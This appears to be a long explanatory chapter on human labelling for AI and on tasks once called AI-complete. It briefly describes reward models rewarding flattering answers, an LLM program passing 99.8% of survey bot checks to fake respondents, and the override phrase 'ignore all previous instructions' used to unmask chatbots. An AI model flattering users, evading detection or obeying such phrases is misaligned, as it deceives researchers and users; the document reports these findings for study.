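It is also unclear how many of the employers were agents. About a third of the February bounties arrived through the programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, though a person may have been directing the software. By 31 May, according to YeckehZaare, 676 of the 779 listings were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as an agent or bot. These labels are weak evidence that most employers were people, because in February every bounty that software had posted was also labelled "human". But the founder, Alexander Liteplo,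 also said in October that people who run or use agents post most of the listings, as Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human*.

Of the 779 May listings, 48.5% involved doing something in the physical world, and requesters had already cancelled 404. One rival marketplace had a single listing and another had none.

People completed some of the jobs. In October, someone earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." Pérez Colomé reports that a Hungarian artist had placed the order. Someone else earned €9 for walking in slow circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes. The listing didn't include a reason.

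The company makes larger claims in *RentAHuman*, its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator: $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, data collection for robotics companies, and a laundromat managed by an AI. The revenue may not come from errands, because a marketplace can earn subscription income even if nobody is hired. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) says that workers could pay $10 a month for a verified profile. Artificial Studio, which sells AI tools of its own, also describes an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which data from February showed no bookings on any profile and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. This second-hand account fits the nearly empty records that Mehta and Deshkumar found in the same month, though the paid jobs in October came later.

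In early December 2026, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries but gave no figure for completed tasks.

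## How human labels trained machines to do the labelling

When a company pays someone to read the total on a smudged invoice, it also gets a training example, the invoice paired with the right answer. With enough examples, it can train a program to read invoices. It then sends people only the invoices that the program reads with low confidence. The company adds their answers to the examples and retrains the program, which leaves less for people to do each round.

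In the rule for deciding when to ask a person, this loop raises *p*, the probability that the machine is right, until asking is rarely worth the price. The loop stalls unless the program can learn the task from examples, new invoices resemble old ones, and the workers are right most of the time.

### ImageNet

A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wanted labelled photographs for most English nouns. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and collected candidate pictures for each one from search engines. Mechanical Turk workers saw a noun with its definition and clicked the pictures that showed it. Several workers checked each picture. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

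From 2010, a yearly contest also used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million labelled pictures for training. Each test picture had only one official label, even if it showed several things, so a program could make five guesses and was marked correct if any matched.

| Year | Accuracy of the winner | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 71.8% | Visual features designed by programmers |
| 2012 | 83.6% | Neural network trained directly on the pictures |
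| 2014 | 93.3% | Deeper neural network |
| 2015 | 96.4% | Much deeper neural network, from Microsoft |

The first three figures are for programs that used only the contest's own training pictures. In 2012 the runner-up reached 73.8% with the same pictures, ten points behind the winner, so the labels alone did not produce the jump. But the winning network had about 60 million adjustable values, and setting them well required a very large number of examples. Russakovsky and colleagues credit the combination of a large training set and software that ran efficiently on graphics processors.

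Reports that programs had overtaken people in 2015 compared that year's winner with a human accuracy of 94.9%. This was the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 pictures before labelling 1,500 from the test, using a screen that listed all 1,000 categories with examples. A second person, who practised less and labelled 258 pictures, scored 88.0%.

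With 1,500 pictures, chance could move Karpathy's score by about one point either way, so Microsoft's lead over him was small but probably real. The lead is much weaker evidence about people in general, because many of the human mistakes came from forgetting that a category existed or from not knowing dog breeds, which made up more than a hundred of the categories. A person who mistakes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier can still see that the picture shows a dog on a sofa.

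The labels also contained mistakes. Workers had confirmed or rejected one suggested noun at a time, so if a search engine returned a picture under the name of a similar object, a worker could easily approve it without thinking of the better name. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) tested this by showing new annotators pictures alongside several possible labels. It reports that for more than 70% of the pictures, annotators accepted some other label at least half as often as the official one. The human labels may largely reflect what the search engines had returned.

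In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 1,000-category validation set, the pictures that researchers most often use to compare programs. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the pictures deserved more than one label, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the categories. With the corrected labels, first-guess accuracy rose by 5% to 6% for multimodal LLMs but by at most 1.2% for programs trained on labelled examples. A likely explanation is that the trained programs had learned some of the labellers' mistakes, which the original labels counted as correct answers.

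Volkov and colleagues got the best labels by having people and LLMs work together. The LLMs, whose development had depended heavily on human labels, were now helping to correct such labels.

### From labels to preferences

An LLM needs no labellers for its first stage of training, because existing text already supplies the correct next word for each prediction. But a program that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. To turn it into a useful assistant, a company has to show it what a good answer is. A request such as "explain the tides to a child" has no single right answer to put in a collection like ImageNet, but people can say which of two explanations they prefer.

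Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about forty contractors and used their work in four steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the LLM trains on these.
2. The LLM produces several answers to a new request, and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons between pairs.
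3. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)) predicts how often people prefer answer A to answer B. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher, 88%.
4. The LLM answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the LLM from drifting too far from where it started.

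In the last step, the reward model scored answers in place of the contractors. The contractors had ranked answers to tens of thousands of requests, and the reward model trained on those rankings could score as many answers as the company wanted. In comparisons, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

This is the ImageNet loop applied to a harder question, and the mistakes are harder to find. Pairs of OpenAI's contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either was careless. The LLM also learns to do whatever earns a high score, much as Foldit players did. If contractors tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model will give those answers higher scores, and the LLM will produce more of them.

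Companies soon stopped using people for some of the comparisons as well. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model used a written list of principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful. People chose the principles and still compared answers for helpfulness.

### Models against the crowd

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli tested whether an LLM could replace crowd workers in social science. They had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sort several thousand tweets and news articles, for instance by topic or by the author's position. ChatGPT received written instructions but no examples. On average, its accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers', and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

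Accuracy here meant agreement with trained research assistants, so people still supplied the ground truth. Gilardi and colleagues also found that ChatGPT agreed with itself across runs more often than two assistants agreed with each other. This consistency is weak evidence of quality, since two runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Later work largely confirmed that models can do such tasks. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites studies in which models were more accurate than crowd workers and even experts, and asks whether linguists could use them in place of human informants. This would differ from replacing labellers. A tweet's topic doesn't depend on who reads it, but a linguist who asks speakers which of two sentences sounds natural is studying their reactions, which a model can only predict.

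Even where there is a right answer, high accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches from each of two parties, and 200 from each are hostile. A model labels the first party's speeches perfectly but mislabels 100 of the second party's other speeches as hostile. It is right about 95% of the speeches, yet the researcher will conclude that the second party gave 50% more hostile speeches than the first. Collecting more speeches won't help, because the mistakes all inflate the same party's count.

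Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test more than 2,000 hypotheses. Even with the best models of the time, about one conclusion in three differed from the one that human labels supported. Newer models probably do better, but a researcher can't tell how much better on a new task without some careful human labels for comparison, which limits the saving that Gilardi and colleagues reported.

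### Workers who use models themselves

A worker earning a few cents for a task has an obvious reason to use a model that can do it for a fraction of a cent. To see how often this happens, Veselovsky and colleagues paid a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used an LLM, based on the style of the summaries and a record of what the workers typed and pasted. Chatbots are an obvious tool for writing summaries, so the figure is a poor guide to simpler tasks such as picking out pictures of dogs.

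In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that paid $15 an hour. They ran it in July and August 2025 on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a rival site popular with academics. They flagged participants who both copied the survey's questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

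Each group had only about fifty people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm that any particular answer came from a model. But the difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance, and some answers are hard to explain unless a model wrote them. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged in the main surveys named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153. Most people said that a red ball was round, while most of the flagged group called it a sphere or spherical.

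The flagged answers were also longer and more alike, and fewer of them asked for the data to be deleted (11.1% against 29.6%). These differences are weaker evidence than they look, because the comparison is nearly one between two platforms. By the reported percentages, 41 of the 46 flagged people were on Mechanical Turk, and all but eight of the unflagged people were on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

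Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the estimate of LLM use to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, nobody was flagged in a version that asked people not to use AI. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the starting rate was only four people in fifty.

### Why copied answers don't add up

A requester can pay three people to answer the same question and take the majority answer. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if all three paste the question into one model that is right 80% of the time and always gives the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The requester has then paid three times for one answer, and the unanimous vote makes it look especially reliable.

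Even a few such workers can matter. If people used models for labelling as often as Xu and Malkin's survey found, at least two of the three voters would be using one on 93% of questions on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2% on Prolific. Using different models and prompts would restore some independence, but models trained on much the same text also share many mistakes.

Dawid and Skene's method doesn't help either, because if most workers copy from one model, it will rate the minority who do their own labelling as unreliable, just as it would the worker who can recognize wolves when most others can't.

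Researchers who use such answers as training data pass one model's mistakes on to another. If they use the answers as a human baseline, they are comparing a model with a model and may report that the gap between humans and machines has closed. The damage is more direct in an opinion survey, because the researcher wants to know what a particular person thinks, and even a sensible answer from anyone or anything else doesn't provide that.

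Language models can also complete surveys without a person present to paste in the answers. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that completed whole surveys as an invented respondent. It passed 99.8% of the questions meant to catch inattentive people and bots. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

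This shows that the attack works, but it doesn't show that the attack is common. Xu and Malkin found no participants using agents that operate a browser, and when they tried Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. But their data come from the summer of 2025, before such agents were widely available, and someone who wants to be paid for fake responses can build an agent that doesn't decline.

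### From a few cents to expert work

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that Amazon closed two related services to new customers on the same day, including SageMaker Ground Truth, its tool for labelling training data. Mechanical Turk shut down on 30 September.

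Amazon gave no reason in its notice for closing Mechanical Turk beyond "an assessment", so it is unclear whether LLMs were the cause. Krista Pawloski, who started working on the platform in 2008 and later helped to organise its workers, blamed years of neglect and the arrival of competitors, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Some insurance and travel companies were still using the platform for data work when Amazon announced the closure. Kauffman thinks Amazon built a business on exploited workers and abandoned it when it no longer suited the company.

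Spending on human data has meanwhile grown. Mercor, an American company founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates to judge and correct AI models' work. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025, and about 91% came from companies that build AI models. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information, and 茄子 (2026) relayed them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The same article lists Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI as competitors and says Surge and Handshake also focus on expert judgements.

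Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. That figure is June's revenue, about $167 million, multiplied by twelve.

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in its network are "getting paid" to train AI. According to 茄子, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the first half of the year. That averages $82 each for five million people. Most must have earned very little or nothing, and few can have made a living from it, so the shift to expert work has not given Mechanical Turk's workers an obvious alternative.

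Foody, who sells specialised knowledge, also argues that demand for it grows as models improve. Spending so far supports his claim. Simple labels have become cheap because models can produce them, and developers now pay for judgements their models can't yet make reliably, such as whether a legal argument is sound. Riley quotes Foody's co-chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, on another kind of knowledge, the "systems, policies and edge cases" particular to one business, which a model won't find in public text.

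Software can also take over some of the judging in these tasks. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that builds copies of office software in which AI agents can practise. If a program can check whether the agent filed the right form, the agent can attempt the task thousands of times without a person judging each attempt. An expert still has to decide what counts as filing it correctly, but only once. Some researchers expect such environments to replace part of the human feedback that Mercor sells.

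### Judgements on which people disagree

Replacing human labellers with models is harder when people have good reason to disagree. Suppose 20% of a population finds a certain joke insulting. If a company asks five people chosen at random and takes the majority answer, it will record the joke as harmless 94.2% of the time. The same calculation made voting look so good for pictures of dogs, but there the 20% were wrong, while the people insulted by the joke may be the people it is about. A program trained on the recorded labels will treat the joke as harmless with great confidence, because its training data contains almost no sign that anyone objected.

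The choice of labellers can matter as much as their number. Sap and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that people who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate harmless text in African American English as toxic. Averaging such ratings would not give the opinion of any actual group.

An LLM could in principle answer on behalf of each group, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of sixty demographic groups. The models matched some groups, such as people over 65, particularly badly, and asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. Later models may imitate groups better, but researchers would still have to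 survey the groups to find out.

One partial solution is to keep each labeller's answers separate instead of taking a vote. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each labeller would judge a comment. A website's moderators could then choose a jury, such as one that was half women, and the model would predict its verdict. When moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the decisions changed. The method needs far fewer human answers than a real jury for every comment would, but it can predict the views only of people like the original labellers, so somebody still has to recruit and pay them.

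## What solved the problems once called AI-complete

Programs trained on human text and human judgements can now do several of the tasks that researchers once called AI-complete, so the label can be checked as if it had been a forecast. If a task requires general intelligence, only a general system should have managed it, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, including some its builders never planned for. If solving one such task solves the others, the same system should have solved them all at about the same time. A program that matches people at one of these tasks and can do nothing else would be evidence against both parts of the claim.

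### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They designed their program to consider only a few moves, chosen by goals such as keeping the king safe, because they thought people played that way. In another article that year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

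In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It worked mainly by searching. A search program considers each legal move, each reply, each reply to that, and so on. It scores the positions it reaches at the end of each sequence with a formula, then picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well.

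A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side means 35¹², or about 3 × 10¹⁸, final positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and would have needed more than 500 years to examine them all. But once a program has found one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it tries the best moves first, this leaves about 3.7 billion final positions, which would have taken Deep Blue 18 seconds.

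Deep Blue could not discuss poetry or even play draughts. After it won its first game against Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

The forecast failed most clearly in chess, where a narrow program beat the world champion and no other task was solved as a result. Yampolskiy left chess off the list of AI-complete problems because a position holds too little information, but he wrote fifteen years after the match, when he could also see that programs beat every human player.

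### Translation after Bar-Hillel

Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could work out which kind of pen was meant in "The box was in the pen", and in 2012 Yampolskiy still listed machine translation as a strong candidate for AI-completeness. By then, free online services were translating between dozens of languages, though often badly. They had learned by counting which phrases tended to correspond in millions of sentences translated by people. From about 2016, neural networks replaced the counting. Both kinds of system could only translate. LLMs, which companies had not built mainly for translation, later overtook both.

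*More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who gives an example much like the box in the pen. An older version of Google Translate rendered "HIP's asthma program", where HIP was a health insurance plan, as the Spanish for "asthma of the hip". ChatGPT translated the same phrase correctly without the rest of the document. It did less well with an advertisement that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies", which it translated literally. Livingstone's colleague from Mexico City found the literal phrase bizarre, and the two of them had probably settled on "toys".

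The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) provides better evidence than two phrases. Every year it tests systems on texts that they are unlikely to have seen. Annotators judge the systems' translations along with a human translation of each text. The best translations form a top group, and the judgements aren't enough to rank them reliably within it.

In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), the human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), it was in the top group for only 6 of 15. Professional annotators marked the errors in the translations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The two years covered different languages, so these results don't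 measure a decline. But the organisers deliberately picked harder texts in 2025, and the human translators still did not regain the lead.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports a similar result from a stricter comparison, based on a separate set of WMT judgements in which annotators label every error by type and severity. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. For English to Spanish it ranked eighth of 15, and two human translations from English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Between 19% and 87% of the passages in the human translations contained at least one error, depending on the language pair and year.

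That last figure is a reason for caution, because the machines beat only one translation, sometimes a poor one, and an excellent translator with plenty of time might still have beaten them. But Bar-Hillel's standard was a qualified translator, and the machines have probably met it for many languages and ordinary kinds of text.

In the 2025 tests, the best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, complicated language, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Speech was the hardest material, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Fiction was the easiest, but the English fiction was two chapters of an amateur story from a website, and the organisers had applied their method for finding hard texts only to news, speech and social media.

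People can also still improve what machines produce. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM that scored the 2026 entries. Machine drafts that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper warns that an LLM judge may be more tolerant of text that follows the structure of the original, as corrected drafts do. If the ranking is right, splitting the work between a machine and a person, as Bar-Hillel advised, still produces the best translations.

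None of this settles whether good translation requires a general system. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, compares general and specialised models, with LLMs scoring translations out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 92.1, Tencent's own translation model 88.5 and Microsoft's translation service 71.1. Tencent's model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. A vendor's automatic scores deserve some suspicion, especially as an earlier Hunyuan model came first in nearly every automatic ranking at WMT in 2025 but did considerably worse with human judges. However, a second automatic judge ranked the three systems in the same order.

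So a fairly small specialised model can come close to the best general ones. But such a model may not be narrow in the way Deep Blue was, because developers usually make one by further training a general language model, which has already learned from all sorts of text, to translate.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of paired sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972.

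Like Bar-Hillel's toy box example, the puzzle depends on knowing how things fit inside other things. The sentences are paired to defeat programs that rely on the surrounding words. Since the two sentences differ by one word, a program that ignores that word will give the same answer to both, so it will get exactly one right in each pair and score 50%.

Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a program can do well by dodging questions. He argued that anything able to answer a well-chosen set of these puzzles would be thinking in the full sense we usually reserve for people. This restates the first half of the AI-complete claim.

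At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right and nobody won the prize, which required 90%. Three years later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected about 44,000 similar puzzles, called WinoGrande, and trained a neural network called RoBERTa on them. It then got 90% of the original puzzles right, compared with 92% for people in an earlier study.

RoBERTa had learned to fill in missing words by training on a large amount of text. It could not hold a conversation, plan a journey or write a program, so it should have failed the puzzles if Levesque was right about what they required. It scored only 79% on a part of WinoGrande from which the researchers had removed puzzles with word associations that gave away the answer, while people scored 94%. Some of the original puzzles were evidently easier for a program than they looked.

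Later LLMs closed most of that gap too. The original puzzles have been on the web so long that a model could get a perfect score in 2026 from memory, so they are no longer much use as a test.

### Five minutes with a stranger

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem was the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it in what is widely regarded as its standard form. An interrogator used a split screen to exchange typed messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific. They played 1,023 games, typically with eight messages each.

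The machines were three LLMs and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA tested whether the interrogators could spot a weak imitation. Two of the LLMs played both with and without a *persona*, a set of instructions to behave like a certain kind of person. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
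|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, and both models passed by this standard when they had a persona. Turing's 1950 forecast was less demanding. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. In the combined results, interrogators were right 62% and 64% of the time against the two models without a persona, so those models also fell within his 70% limit, about 25 years later than he expected.

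The 73% win rate is peculiar because a perfect imitation would leave the interrogator guessing and win only half the time. If interrogators had reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 with its persona, they would have been right 73% of the time. The model and the people must therefore have written differently, and interrogators took the model's writing to be more human.

The persona was a rather introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words. The model was also instructed not to have "expansive world knowledge". Most interrogators would not have probed for it, since they made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were more likely than usual to be correct when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something.

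Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and intelligence only indirectly. They don't think simple tricks explain the result, because to win, the machine had to seem more human than a real person. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if interrogators judge mainly by style, a machine that fits their idea of a person can beat a person who doesn't.

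The experiment also supports the objection that a program can pass without solving the problems it is given. GPT-4.5 could translate a Russian letter, but it probably would not have done so while pretending to be a 19-year-old who spoke only English.

Models have improved since GPT-4.5, and a short chat with an untrained judge is no longer a hard test for them. To make the test harder, Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts. Few people in their games tried the tactics that worked best, such as saying something bizarre or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions.

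### Programming

Yampolskiy called programming AI-hard and wrote in 2012 that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex, a language model with extra training on public code, solved 29% of 164 short programming exercises on the first attempt. By 2024 the best models solved more than 90% of them.

Researchers then began testing programs on repairs to real software. SWE-bench, a test released in 2023, gives a program an open-source project's code and a fault report, then runs the project's own checks on the repair. At first, the best model fixed about 2% of the faults. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 81% of a 500-fault selection that people had screened for fairness. The selection was probably easier than the full set, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

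In 2026 people use LLM agents to write, run and correct whole programs from a description in ordinary language. In October an internal Claude model also found an algorithm for 3-SAT that no person had found, which went beyond the student assignments Yampolskiy had in mind.

Under Yampolskiy's definition, a program must also meet the unstated requirements, but automatic checks mostly cover the stated ones. In 2025 the research group METR examined repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released early that year. The repairs passed the automatic checks on 38% of 18 tasks, but none were ready for a project's maintainers to accept, because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code. Later models are much better, but they still finish less of the job than a high score on automatic checks suggests.

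He gave "Write a program to pass Turing Test" as an example of an assignment that people could not complete. It is now fairly easy. The program has to send each of the judge's messages to GPT-4.5 with the right persona and return the answer after a plausible delay, roughly as Jones and Bergen's software did.

### Driving

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2004 that it was hard to imagine writing rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. This is Polanyi's point that people have skills they cannot explain. The same year, the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one covered about seven miles of a course more than 140 miles long. In 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course.

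Driving on city streets took longer. In 2021 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had been promising self-driving cars for years, wrote that general self-driving was hard because it required solving a large part of "real-world AI". He meant something close to AI-complete, though he did not use the term.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2026 it was carrying passengers in several American cities. Its cars combine cameras, radar and laser scanners with detailed maps and neural networks trained for driving. In a study of 56.7 million miles, company researchers and colleagues found that the cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. That distance is too short to compare deaths, because American drivers cause roughly one death every 80 million miles.

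Waymo's cars operate only in areas the company has chosen, whereas a person can drive in a strange town without a prepared map. When a car's software cannot determine what to do, it can send a query to a remote worker, who answers without driving the car. This is very nearly Shahaf and Amir's machine with a human oracle, and it depends on how quickly the workers can answer. When a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the workers fell behind, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic.

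### Three explanations

| Task | Who thought it needed something like general intelligence | What reached roughly human level | Could the same system do the other tasks? | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | Deep Blue, 1997 | No | Ordinary phones beat the champion |
| Translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | LLMs, about 2024 | Most of them | Often ahead of commissioned human work, weaker on unusual text |
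| Pronoun puzzles | Levesque, 2011 | RoBERTa with special training, 2019 | No | Solved and little used |
| Turing test | Yampolskiy, 2012 | GPT-4.5 with a persona, 2025 | Most of them | Five-minute version passed |
| Programming | Yampolskiy, 2012 | LLM agents, on many tasks, by 2025 | Most of them | In daily use, with people checking |
| Driving | Musk, 2021 | Waymo, in chosen areas, 2020s | No | Driverless taxis with remote help |

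One explanation is that these tasks never needed general intelligence. One narrow system that succeeds at a task is enough to show this for that task, and narrow systems have succeeded at chess, the pronoun puzzles and, to the extent that it has been solved, driving. A general system's success is much weaker evidence that a task needs general intelligence. An LLM translates well, but a narrower program might too, and Tencent's small model suggests that translation may need less than Bar-Hillel thought.

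This explanation works badly for conversation and programming. People spent decades on narrow chatbots and on programs that write programs, and neither approached human performance outside a small area. ELIZA still beat GPT-4o by a couple of points in the Turing test experiment, but many of the people who judged it human did so because they thought no AI would be so rude.

A second explanation is that the claim was roughly right, because the LLMs that solved these problems are fairly general. Translation, conversation and programming all reached something like human level between about 2023 and 2025, and the same models handled all three. Someone who believed in AI-completeness in 1990 could fairly call this a successful forecast.

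However, the tasks may have been solved around the same time because companies train LLMs on text that contains translations, conversations and computer code. A model that learns to predict all of this text learns something about each task. This shared training could explain the progress even if solving one task doesn't solve the others. One could distinguish the two explanations by training a system on a single task and testing what else it can do.

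Work on translation did help to solve the other problems. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's LLMs, in a 2017 paper and tested it mainly on translation. The network they trained to translate English into German could do only that, but when other researchers trained networks of the same design on general text, they got systems that could converse and write code. The translation work supplied a method, and people still had to train new systems with it, whereas Mueller's remark about daydreaming implied that solving one problem would solve all the rest.

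People were still well ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the spatial puzzles that Ding and colleagues set in November 2026. The model could translate and converse at a human level but had a lot of trouble dragging a sofa round a corner, so human-level translation or conversation does not guarantee every other human ability.

A defender of the claim can answer that LLMs don't yet translate or converse at a human level, and that the tests captured only part of the problem. This third explanation is partly right in nearly every case. Five minutes of small talk is a small part of conversation, and a project's automatic checks test only part of what makes a program good. Chess is the exception, because winning games against the best player is the whole task.

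But anyone can give this answer after any result, so it is worth taking seriously only when someone names the missing part beforehand and then tests for it. With WinoGrande, the answer held up for a while, because removing the easy clues brought back a gap of 15 points between people and the best program. WMT's harder texts did not bring back a human lead, so for translation the missing part would now have to be something more specific, such as poetry or jokes.

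The three explanations are compatible, and different ones fit different tasks. Chess and the pronoun puzzles never required general intelligence. Systems with a good deal of general intelligence, though less than a person has, solved conversation and programming. Translation is somewhere between these cases, and driving is only partly solved.

### The AI effect

People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit called the *AI effect*. Its best-known description is in Hofstadter's 1979 book, where he credits it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." That same year, the historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking. No machine could satisfy critics who always respond this way.

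The usual reply to the charge of moving the goalposts is that a test can turn out to be a bad one. Von Ahn and colleagues reasonably rejected a test of understanding because a program could pass it by looking up paragraphs in a stolen book. Newell, Shaw and Simon were interested in chess because they thought it would lead to the core of human intellect. Deep Blue won without getting close to that core, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor guide to it.

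A revision like this is fair if the reason for it would have persuaded people before the machine succeeded. In 1979 Hofstadter would surely have agreed that a machine that could only play chess was not generally intelligent, since that was the point of his forecast. He also had to give up the belief that playing chess well requires thought. Similarly, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop Levesque's challenge, later co-wrote a history of it, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that programs had beaten the test and asked what a better one would need.

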